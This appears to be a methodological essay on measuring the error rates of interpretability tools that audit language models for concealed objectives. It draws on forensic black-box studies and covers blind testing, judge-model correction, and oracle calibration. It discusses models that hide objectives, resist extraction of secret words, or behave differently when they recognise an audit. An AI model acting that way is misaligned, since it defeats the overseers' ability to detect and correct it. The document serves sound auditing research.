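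A developer would make a mistake by using its own interpretability team as the auditors, because the team knows which kinds of explanation to distrust and a customer's staff may not. If customers will use a cheap AI model as the auditor, the study should use that model too.

Missing answers were also common. In the FBI firearm study, at least 32% of the examiners who signed up never took part, and those who did left about 35% of the comparisons unanswered. Even the FBI's well-regarded fingerprint study lost a third of the people who signed up, although the rest answered almost everything.

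Missing answers wouldn't bias the error rate if they were missing at random, but Khan and Carriquiry found signs that they weren't. In a study of palm prints, examiners employed outside the United States made half the false matches, although they were only 18% of the active participants. They were 19% of the examiners in Khan and Carriquiry's analysis but 29% of those who had left more than half their cases blank. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners at unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups with higher error rates did not. The evidence is modest, but it suggests that some of the missing answers would have been wrong more often than the ones the study received.

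In a study of an interpretability tool, unfinished cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Long transcripts are more likely to exhaust an auditor's budget, and an AI auditor is more likely to refuse a case that involves blackmail than one about chocolate recipes. A developer who drops unfinished cases may be dropping the hardest ones.

The firearm studies also used unrepresentative guns and bullets. Cuellar and colleagues found no study that reported using damaged or corroded guns, and the choice of gun makes a large difference. In the FBI study, which included 27 Beretta pistols of the same model, examiners correctly ruled out a match in 26% to 86% of comparisons between cartridge cases from different guns, depending on which Beretta was involved. If pistols of one model vary this much, AI models trained to have different hidden objectives could easily vary as much or more.

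Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, reply that a study with just one of these flaws can still contribute to a larger body of evidence. They agree that the research as a whole must avoid the flaws, and that so far it apparently hasn't. Their point is strongest when different studies have different flaws. A study with few guns but complete answers and one with many guns but missing answers can each partly make up for the other's weakness. But if every study relies on volunteers, combining them only makes the estimate for volunteers more precise. Ten interpretability studies that all use models trained on invented documents would likewise add little to what we know about other kinds of model.

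Practitioners have since accepted part of the criticism. In a later study, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons of bullets, including damaged ones. The Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mainly of firearm examiners, then considered what the results meant for casework. Its *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) warns that quoting one overall error rate is likely to mislead, because results varied with the gun, the ammunition, the condition of the bullet and the examiner. A few participants made a disproportionate share of the errors.

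The group explains that any overall figure depends on the mix of cases. If the study had used only Ruger P95D pistols with one type of ammunition, examiners would probably have given many more correct answers and far fewer inconclusive ones than if it had used only Glock 17s. Likewise, the example pipeline's average over 20 objectives would change if the developer replaced five of the hard ones with easy ones, so the report needs a result for each objective.

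### Testing examiners without their knowledge

In all these studies the examiners knew they were being tested. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that several national organisations have recommended testing examiners without their knowledge, but few laboratories do this.

The Houston Forensic Science Center began testing its firearm examiners this way in December 2015. Staff from a separate quality division fire guns that the police are about to destroy, or guns of their own, then package the bullets and cartridge cases as the police would and submit them as ordinary evidence. Mock cases now make up about 5% of the section's work, or roughly one a month. Examiners know about the programme but not which cases are mock.

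By June 2021, 11 examiners had completed 51 mock cases without a false match or wrong elimination. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40% of all comparisons and in 74% of the 143 where the items came from different guns. They gave a definite answer in only 37 of those 143. Two examiners also had to agree on each answer, so the results don't show how often one examiner working alone would have been wrong.

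The programme also provided some evidence about how people behave when they notice a test. The laboratory gave examiners a gift card if they correctly identified a mock case and charged them a dollar if they mistook a real case for a mock one. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, and others, compared the cases that examiners had identified as mock with those they hadn't. The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour when they know someone is observing them. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), three of the 11 examiners had spotted mock cases, and examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew a case was mock.

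The effect is plausible. In a survey, firearm examiners said about 20% of their ordinary cases were inconclusive, while the rate in some studies has exceeded 50%. An examiner can avoid a mistake on a test by not committing to an answer. But three examiners is a very small sample, and neither they nor the cases they noticed were randomly selected. One recognised a mock case because the gun smelled too old. If unusual guns also leave unusual marks, examiners might have found those cases inconclusive anyway.

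Other researchers have criticised the analysis, and by March 2026 the journal that published it had opened an investigation. Stout doubts that the result applies to all of the country's roughly 900 examiners. Itiel Dror, who studies cognitive bias, wrote that the Houston data refute the black-box studies conducted so far, but the data come from only three examiners, far too few to establish that. In the 2023 proficiency test, examiners knew they were being tested and still made many false matches, so people don't always become cautious when they know about a test.

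### When a model recognises the test

Unlike an examiner, the NLA receives only a fixed prompt and one activation each time, so any sign of a test has to come from that activation. But the target model and an AI auditor both read text that could reveal the study.

A target that recognises a test may change its behaviour. One of the 60 models might pursue its objective in ordinary conversations but drop it when the prompts look like an audit, and the NLA would then be right to report nothing. Or the model might think more about hiding its objective, which could make the objective easier to find than in normal use. Unlike with the Houston examiners, we can't say whether the study is more likely to overestimate or underestimate the tool's accuracy. The developer can check for this effect by writing each of the 100 prompts in two versions, one that reads like an audit question and one that reads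 like a customer's request, and comparing the results.

For a tool that detects test awareness, the problem is worse because the study is a test. Prompts the developer writes as negative cases may make the target suspicious, and a correct reading would then count as a false positive. Real user conversations are safer negative cases, though some of them are about evaluations.

An AI auditor may recognise the models. The auditor that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose had no knowledge of their model organism, but the training data of newer AI models will include descriptions of today's public organisms. An auditor can also guess from its instructions. If asked to find the hidden objective, it will reasonably assume there is one, and in most published exercises it would be right. The instructions should say that some models have no hidden objective, and the study should include enough of these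 models to make this true in practice.

Researchers can measure the effect much better on an AI auditor than on people. They can run the same auditor on the same model many times, telling it in a random half of the runs that this is an exercise and in the other half that the company will use its verdict to decide whether to release the model. Because the message is assigned at random, a difference in the verdicts can't come from differences between the cases, as it might have in Houston. The auditor may not believe what it is told, so it makes sense to ask it after each verdict whether it did.

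A company that already uses AI auditors on large numbers of transcripts could also copy the Houston programme and slip in a few transcripts with known answers. Someone would have to check that the planted transcripts look like the rest. Stout says his staff are still trying to make test bullets that look as if they have passed through a person and hit a wall.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

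An error rate from one run of the pipeline does not show that its answers are repeatable, because another run might give different ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate explanations with some randomness, so an NLA can describe the same activation differently each time. The developer in the example should therefore run the pipeline several times on each model and count how often the result changes.

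If the tool takes questions, the developer should also vary their wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw oracle scores shift by about ten points with the wording of a question. One version asked why the assistant had given an answer, and another asked whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern. The second version suggests an answer, so some change isn't surprising, but auditors will ask both kinds of question.

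A change in the average score also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Suppose an oracle answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy under one wording and 60% under another. It may have changed its answer on only 10% of the cases, each time from right to wrong. Or it may have changed its answer on 70% of the cases, from right to wrong on 40% and from wrong to right on 30%. An auditor could tolerate the first oracle much more easily than the second, so the study should compare the answers case by case.

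Simple agreement can be misleading when positives are rare. If a tool flagged a random 5% of cases in each run, two runs would agree on about 90% of cases, because most cases would go unflagged both times. Yet the second run would flag only one in 20 of the cases flagged in the first. The study should therefore report the share of flags that recur as well as the overall agreement.

To measure reproducibility, the study has to vary both the auditor and the tool. The developer varies the tool by retraining the NLA from a new random seed, which changes the random choices made during training, and then runs the study on both versions. This is expensive, but the seed can make a large difference, as it did in Bazzani and Mossing's test for invented information.

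With three NLAs and three auditors, the example would produce 1,620 verdicts, but still from only 180 models and 20 objectives. The extra verdicts show how much the choice of NLA or auditor matters, but they don't make the set of models more representative.

SAEs show how two versions of a tool can have similar scores and different contents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million activations and compared them with a version trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the larger version. A feature counted as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same counterpart and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. These are the shares of features that met this standard for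 the language model Gemma 2 2B:

| Training activations | BatchTopK design | ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The smaller SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the large one, so a developer who checked only reconstruction would have thought them nearly interchangeable. Many of the feature pairs that did not meet the standard had little in common. For example, one feature in a small SAE responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

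The experiment varied the amount of training data, not the seed, so it doesn't show how much two SAEs trained on the same data would differ. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial differences between seeds too. But they also cite evidence that the features which change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and together cover much the same directions each time. Two SAEs may therefore capture similar information but divide it up differently. This is little help to an auditor whose evidence is one feature, such as the "knowing rule-breaking" feature in the Mythos Preview audit. Before relying on such a feature, the auditor should check whether a retrained SAE has a similar one that is active on the same tokens.

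### Checking the judge model

Both the pipeline and the study may depend on a judge model. In the example, the pipeline uses one judge to find explanations that describe an objective. If auditors have to name the objective as well as detect it, the study may use another judge to check their answers. An error by either judge would look like an error by the tool or the auditor.

The usual check is to have people grade a sample by hand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found 97% agreement for their test-awareness judge, or five or six disagreements among 186 explanations. The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task formatted like one.

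The 97% doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss references to a test or to report ones that aren't there. If only ten of the 186 explanations had referred to a test, a judge that missed five of them and got everything else right would still have scored 97%. The sample should therefore include plenty of explanations of both kinds, and the study should report agreement on each. The graders shouldn't know whether an explanation came from an evaluation or from real use, and at least two of them should grade every item separately. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before disagreements with the judge can be counted as its errors.

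For their automated audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues froze the judge's instructions before grading all the runs, which prevented anyone from changing the standard to suit the results. But they had already adjusted those instructions to match their own grades on 22 reports, so the judge's agreement with those grades is not an independent check.

Such a match can be misleading. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of the instructions, and each has a true agreement rate of 80% with human graders. If the versions made their mistakes independently, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one of them agreed on 20 or more of the 22 reports. The developer would keep that version and report an agreement of at least 91%, although it is no better than the others. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions share many of their mistakes. Adjusting the instructions may well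 improve them, but the developer can measure the improvement only on reports that were not used to make the adjustments.

The same applies to every setting that someone chose by looking at results, including the layer and the threshold of five explanations. The developer in the example needs to make these choices on a separate group of models whose objectives don't appear among the 20 in the test. Holding back some reports or transcripts from the same models wouldn't be enough, because a judge adjusted on reports about one objective may be tuned to the words that describe it.

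## Calculating and reporting the error rates

When the blind study is over, the outside organisation matches each result to the right answer. Suppose the concealed-objective pipeline produced these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a concealed objective | 42 | 12 | 6 | 60 |
| Controls | 3 | 100 | 17 | 120 |

The auditors' verdicts would fill a second table of the same kind, and the developer would analyse it in the same way.

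### Sensitivity and false positive rate

The pipeline's sensitivity is the share of the 60 concealing models that it flagged, and its false positive rate is the share of the 120 controls that it flagged. The developer can calculate each rate over all cases or only over the cases that the pipeline decided:

| | All cases | Decided cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 42/60 = 70% | 42/54 = 78% |
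| False positive rate | 3/120 = 2.5% | 3/103 = 2.9% |
| Controls correctly cleared | 100/120 = 83% | 100/103 = 97% |

The choice barely changes the false positive rate here, but it greatly changes the last row. A customer who reads "97% of clean models correctly cleared" would not expect the pipeline to leave one in seven clean models undecided.

### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Forensic scientists have argued for years about which of these columns to report. PCAST wants juries to hear the false positive rate for decided cases, because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite answer. Its example is a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. The false positive rate over all tests would be 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong.

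Leaving out inconclusive answers can also make a method look more accurate than it is. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical method that recognises one same-source pair in 100 and answers "inconclusive" on the other 99. If the inconclusive answers are excluded, its sensitivity is 100%. In the paper's own study, 228 firearm examiners made 1,811 comparisons. When the cartridge cases came from different guns, 99.1% of the examiners' definite answers were correct. But they answered correctly in only 63.5% of all different-gun comparisons, because they called 36% of them inconclusive.

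Researchers disagreed about the same choice in handwriting comparison. In 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers, examiners had wrongly attributed the samples to one person 114 times, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that this calculation effectively treats inconclusive answers as correct. Excluding those answers gives a rate of 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive answers neither as errors nor as correct, and had also reported the other rate. Both figures are right. The first is the chance that an examiner wrongly links two writers, and the second is that chance when the examiner gives a definite answer.

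Other critics want to count some inconclusive answers as mistakes. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight articles on the subject, including one in which Dror and Scurich propose that a panel of experts, or the majority view in a study, should decide which comparisons contain enough information for a definite answer. Answering "inconclusive" on those comparisons would then count as an error. Guyll and colleagues object that a correct answer of "different guns" would also count as an error if the panel thought the evidence insufficient, and that the panel itself could be mistaken. This objection is strong because a study with known answers is much less useful if opinion can overrule them.

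Still, the proposal addresses a real weakness. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) points out that an inconclusive option lets examiners avoid every comparison in which noise makes a mistake likely. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses decision theory to defend the option. For instance, an auditor who is 60% sure is right to answer "cannot tell" if a wrong verdict would be much worse than another week of tests.

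Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommend publishing the whole table. They compare two hypothetical methods that each wrongly match 1% of different-source pairs and wrongly exclude 1% of same-source pairs. The first method gives inconclusive answers four times as often for different-source pairs as for same-source pairs, and the second has the opposite ratio. An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence of different sources with the first method and of the same source with the second, which nobody could tell from the two error rates.

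Publishing the table is the best policy for interpretability tools too, because readers can calculate whichever rate they need. The rate they need depends on what they do with undecided models. A company that releases undecided models would stop 70% of the 60 concealing models. If it held the undecided models back, it would stop 48 of the 60 (80%), but it would also hold back 20 of the 120 controls (17%).

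### How high the true rate could be

Another set of 120 controls might have produced one false positive or six. PCAST therefore reports each false positive rate with an upper 95% bound. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a study would have less than a 5% chance of finding so few false positives.

The bound is easiest to calculate when the study finds no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

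upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool makes no errors in 100 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is 3.0%. With only ten cases, the bound is 26%, so a tool that made no mistakes on ten clean models could still wrongly flag about a quarter of clean models.

When the study finds x errors, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of x or fewer errors is 5%:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to x

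Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Statistical software can solve this exact binomial equation. The bound is 6.3% for three false positives among all 120 controls and 7.4% for three among the 103 decided controls. For two flags among the 50 Claude Code transcripts, it is about 12%, so if the NLA measure flags 10% of transcripts in an evaluation, all of those flags could be false positives.

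Other accepted methods give slightly different bounds. For zero errors in 100 cases, the four methods that PCAST lists give bounds from 1.9% to 3.2%, so a developer should choose a method before seeing the results and state which one they used.

PCAST says that a reliable forensic method needs a false positive rate below 5%, perhaps well below. The pipeline's measured rate of 2.5% meets that condition, but its upper bound of 6.3% does not. To bring the bound down to 5%, the developer would have needed 153 controls with three errors, or 59 with none.

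The cautious figure for sensitivity is a lower bound, because the danger is overestimating it. The pipeline flagged 42 of 60 concealing models, which gives a lower 95% bound of about 59%.

### Cases that are not independent

These bounds assume that the cases are independent. In the example, three training methods each produced 20 controls of each of two kinds, so the 120 controls come from six recipes. If one recipe leaves traces for which the NLA produces false reports of an objective, the pipeline may flag several of that recipe's 20 models for the same reason.

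A standard correction converts the number of cases into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. ρ is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than cases from different groups, and 1 if they always agree. With 20 models per recipe and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 120 controls give about as much information as 41 independent ones. The measured rate of 2.5% would then correspond to about one error in 41 cases, and the upper bound would rise from 6.3% to about 11%.

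Adding recipes would help more than adding models. With the same correlation, 120 controls from 12 recipes would be equivalent to about 63 independent controls, while 240 controls from the original six recipes would be equivalent to 49.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, because three false positives are too few to estimate a correlation. The developer should at least report which recipes the false positives came from. If all three came from one recipe, the pipeline flagged 15% of that recipe's controls and none of the 100 controls from other recipes. A customer whose model had similar training would need to know the 15% rate, which has an upper bound of 34%.

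Counting explanations instead of models would make the problem much worse. The pipeline reads 100 explanations for each model, or 12,000 for the controls. If it had made no mistakes, the bound would be 2.5% for 120 models, but a developer who treated the explanations as 12,000 independent tests could quote 0.025%. Explanations of the same model share its quirks, and tokens from the same transcript share most of their context. If the results for 50 tokens had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent tokens.

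Published studies contain large groups of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 896 times with each set of tools, but on only 14 hidden behaviours. With ordinary chat access, it found the behaviour called Animal Welfare in 60 of 64 runs and Defer To Users in 17 of 64. More runs would make those two rates more precise, but wouldn't show how the investigator would do on a fifteenth behaviour.

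*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested each oracle on 6,000 samples from only 20 secret words. One oracle was right 83% of the time when the word was "moon" and 12% when it was "rock". Its accuracies on the 20 words imply a correlation of about 0.18 between results on samples that share a word. For estimating accuracy on new words, the 6,000 samples therefore give about as much information as 110 independent ones.

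A more flexible remedy is to draw whole groups at random, allowing repeats, then recalculate the rate each time and see how much it varies. Torrielli and colleagues did this with secret words, and their ranking of methods held up in nearly every repetition. Guyll and colleagues used a similar procedure because some examiners often answered "inconclusive" on different-gun comparisons and others almost never did. This approach works less well with only six recipes, especially if most produced no errors.

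### How much a flag should change the auditor's mind

A customer whose model is flagged wants to know the chance that it has a concealed objective. In the study, 42 of the 45 flagged models (93%) had one. That figure is so high partly because the developer gave a third of the models a concealed objective, and such objectives may be much rarer among customers' models.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common concealed objectives are. It compares how often the pipeline flags the two kinds of model:

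likelihood ratio = sensitivity / false positive rate = 0.70 / 0.025 = 28

Both rates must include the undecided cases, because the rates measure how often each kind of model is flagged. Using the upper bound of 6.3% instead of 2.5% lowers the ratio to about 11.

To get from this ratio to the customer's answer, someone has to supply the base rate, p, which is the share of models that have a concealed objective before any test. PCAST gives the formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

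chance that a flag is right = LR / (LR + (1 − p)/p)

If one model in 100 has a concealed objective, (1 − p)/p is 99, and the chance is 28/(28 + 99), or 22%. Counting models gives the same answer. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a concealed objective and the pipeline flags 70 of them. It also flags 2.5% of the other 9,900, or about 248. So about 70 of 318 flags are right. The result depends heavily on both the base rate and the false positive rate:

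| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (measured) | 28 | 76% | 22% | 3% |
| 6.3% (upper bound) | 11 | 55% | 10% | 1% |
| 11% (upper bound allowing for recipes) | 6 | 41% | 6% | 0.6% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100, most flags are false alarms in every row. A flag raises the chance that a model is deceptive from 1% to between 6% and 22%. That would justify a closer investigation, but it would be a poor reason to accuse a developer of releasing a deceptive model.

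The other two results also have likelihood ratios. The pipeline cleared 20% of concealing models and 83% of controls, a ratio of 0.24, so clearing a model lowers the chance of a concealed objective from 1% to about 0.24%. The ratio for "cannot tell" is 10% divided by 14%, or 0.71, which is very weak evidence that the model is clean. Inconclusive answers can be stronger evidence than that. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, an inconclusive answer made it about three times as likely that the cartridge cases came from different guns with one model of pistol, and 56 times as likely with the other.

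Two positive results from independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 28, would have a combined ratio of 784 and raise a 1% probability to 89%. Running the same pipeline twice would raise it far less, because the two runs are not independent.

Nobody knows how common concealed objectives are, and PCAST notes that different people may start from very different beliefs. The developer can publish the likelihood ratio with a table like the one above and let readers choose the base rate.

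### Correcting for a judge model's errors

A correction is necessary when a judge model does the scoring, for example by counting how many explanations refer to a test. The pipeline's own judge needs no correction, because its mistakes already affect the counts in the first table.

Suppose a judge finds such a reference in 10% of 2,000 explanations. To learn how reliable it is, people label another 200, of which 100 refer to a test and 100 don't. The judge recognises 90 of the first group and wrongly marks five of the second, so its sensitivity, s, is 90% and its false positive rate, f, is 5%. If θ is the true share, the judge should report:

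observed share = θs + (1 − θ)f

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange this to recover θ, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Here θ is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%, so the judge's raw figure was nearly twice the corrected one. Because the correction relies on 200 labels, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from zero to about 10%. Having the judge read more explanations would hardly narrow it, since about nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled explanations that didn't refer to a test. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot to find out which kind of label is most needed.

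The formula assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge does better than chance, and that its error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the material it scores. The two may have different shares of positives, as they do here, but positives must be equally hard to judge in both, and so must negatives. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the two samples are independent when deriving the estimate's variance.

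The assumption of equal error rates can easily be wrong when a developer compares two tools. Suppose the judge marks 10% of explanations from each of two NLAs, but the second NLA's explanations are vaguer and the judge's false positive rate on them is 8%. The true share is then 5.9% for the first and 2.4% for the second. Anyone who reused the first NLA's error rates for the second would conclude that there was no difference.

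*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such reuse can reverse a result. Judge models marked the answers that two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. For one judge, s − f was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In one comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models, the corrected estimate confidently favoured the wrong model. In a simulation with a similarly weak judge, the shared correction was worse than no correction once the gap between the models was large enough.

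Dividing by s − f magnifies every error in the inputs, so the correction works badly when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f and its uncertainty for each model. If s − f is close to zero, the developer needs a better judge or more human grading.

The same formula can estimate how common concealed objectives are. If the pipeline flagged 5% of 1,000 customers' models, the estimate would be (0.05 − 0.025)/(0.70 − 0.025), or 3.7%. But the pipeline's false positive rate could be as high as 6.3%, in which case false alarms could account for every flag.

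### Whether an oracle's confidence can be used

The pipeline treats all flags alike, although some may be much more reliable than others. If a tool estimated how likely each answer was to be right, auditors could set the doubtful ones aside. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting such a confidence score from activation oracles. They used four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on secret-word models like those in the Taboo test. Each oracle had 6,000 samples, one for each combination of the 20 secret words, 100 messages to the target and three questions for the oracle.

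Their simplest method was to ask the oracle to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They also offered it five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and used the probability it gave to "very high". The third score was the probability it gave to the answer word itself. For the fourth, they sampled 20 answers and measured the share that matched the most common one. For the fifth, forced choice, they gave the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it gave them.

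A score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. They also calculated the AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These are the ranges across the four oracles:

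| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. The probabilities the oracles assigned to the labels contained some information about whether an answer was right, which made them a better guide than the written scores.

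Forced choice did best, and the most confident half of its answers were at least 90% correct on every oracle. It also found the secret word in a third to a half of the cases where the oracle's own answer had named none of the 20 words. But auditors looking for an unknown objective have no list of candidate words to choose from. Every target in the study also had a secret, so the study gives no false positive rate, and forced choice would name a word even for a model that had no secret.

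Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among sampled answers when there is no list and there are no labelled examples. Its AUROC is good enough to decide which answers to investigate first, but its calibration is less dependable because it varies with the oracle and with how random the sampling is. They found that five labelled secret words were usually enough to choose a good setting.

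Adjusting a useless score with labels can also make it look calibrated. When the researchers fitted an adjustment to one oracle's written numbers on a random half of the samples, the calibration error on the other half fell from 0.58 to 0.01. The adjustment had replaced nearly every number with the oracle's overall accuracy, which is well calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. When they fitted the same kind of adjustment on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error was 0.22. Random halves contain the same words, so only the second test shows how well the adjustment works on a new secret word.

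If a developer uses agreement in an audit, the cut-off below which an answer counts as "cannot tell" is one more setting to fix before the study begins.

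## Using a tested tool on a new model

A blind study measures a tool's error rates on a particular set of models, but auditors will mostly use the tool on models released later. Those rates apply to a new model only if the tool reads the new model's activations about as well as before and the property auditors are looking for appears in those activations in much the same way.

A tool that works well on one model can do much worse on a close relative, even if the tool is unchanged. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made versions of Qwen3-8B that each hide a secret word, like the Taboo models. They trained some to give helpful hints and others, the strict models, to refuse attempts to extract the word. They then used an oracle trained on ordinary Qwen3-8B to read activations from the models' replies. On replies to requests for a hint, the oracle named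 the word 94% of the time for the helpful models and 44% for the strict ones. On the strict models' replies to extraction attempts, it never named the word. The oracle, the words and the underlying model were the same in all these tests.

### How well tools carry over to fine-tuned models

Developers often use an NLA on a slightly different model from the one they built it for. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically build theirs from early snapshots of Claude models.

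*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tested each of the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models on fine-tuned versions of its target model, without retraining the NLA. On lightly fine-tuned versions, reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest target, Llama 3.3 70B. But a new release can involve much heavier training, and good reconstruction doesn't show that the explanations are true.

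Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied the same four verbalizers to 12 models that each hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of tokens. At tokens where all three versions of a model had read identical text, the explanations named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizers must therefore have picked up a difference in the activations. But every model in this test hid a word, so the 2.8% isn't a false positive rate for models that hide nothing.

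An auditor can also measure how far a new model has moved from the old one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues run the same prompt through both models, take the activations at the same token and layer, and scale them to the same length. They then calculate:

activation shift = (squared distance between the new and old activations) / σ²

Here σ² is the average squared distance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts from their mean. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left the activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as the original model's activations usually vary between prompts.

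A developer could record the shift for every model in a validation study and check whether a new model's shift falls within that range. A large shift is a good reason to test the tool again, but a small one is only weak evidence that the tool still works. In the secret-word experiment, the average activation on hint prompts shifted slightly less in the strict models than in the helpful ones (a distance of about 27, compared with 30), yet the oracle did much worse on the strict models.

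### When the oracle learns from the suspect

In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, training a new oracle on the suspect model's own activations made the oracle worse at finding the word the model was hiding.

The experiment used five secret words, "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Each word had four models, two helpful and two strict. One of each pair was trained only on data about the secret word, and the other on an equal mix of that data and ordinary conversations. All the oracles were adapted copies of Qwen3-8B trained on the same questions and answers. They differed only in which model supplied the activations: ordinary Qwen, a model hiding the word being tested, or a model hiding one of the other four words.

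The researchers then gave each target 100 prompts of each of five kinds, generally three times each. They passed the activations from layer 18, halfway through the model, to the oracles and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" These are the shares of correct answers when the target had been asked for a hint, averaged over the five words:

| Target model | Oracle trained on ordinary Qwen | Oracle trained on a different word | Oracle trained on the same word |
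|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, secret-word data only | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Helpful, half ordinary data | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Strict, secret-word data only | 44% | 39% | 37% |

The paper presents the top row as an average over all five kinds of prompt, but those figures match its detailed results only for hints. The gap between the last two columns is large in the top row and small in the others. A real model under suspicion will have been trained mostly on ordinary data, so the effect could be much weaker in practice.

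The oracles could still read other words, but less well than before. When the helpful models in the top row gave a fixed neutral reply such as "I understand", the oracle trained on ordinary Qwen found the word 68% of the time. Oracles trained on a different word found it 4% of the time, and those trained on the same word almost never did. On unrelated questions, such as sums, no oracle found the word.

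A further test, on a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", shows that the blind spot depends on what the oracle was trained on. When the model gave hints, the ordinary oracle assigned "leaf" a probability of 0.060, while the oracle trained on "leaf" assigned it 0.011. The oracle trained on "moon" assigned "leaf" 0.069 but reduced the probability of "moon" from 0.320 to 0.143.

The information had apparently reached the oracle. On hint prompts, a linear probe on activations near the end of the oracle could pick the right word out of five about 93% of the time, almost as often as in the ordinary oracle. But the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same ten targets, so it may have learned to recognise each target instead of its word. A better test is to remove the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23. This raised the probability of the hidden word by a factor of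 1.5 to 3, though not to the ordinary oracle's level. Training had therefore changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

An oracle's confidence would have given an auditor little warning of its blind spot. On hints about "leaf", the oracle trained on that word gave its top answer a probability of 0.86 but gave "leaf" only 0.28. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the failing oracles usually stayed confident. This is clearest for the strict models, where the blind spot was small. For the helpful models trained only on secret-word data, the failing oracles were less confident than the ordinary one on hints, but so were oracles trained on other words, so low confidence would not have told an auditor which word an oracle failed to detect.

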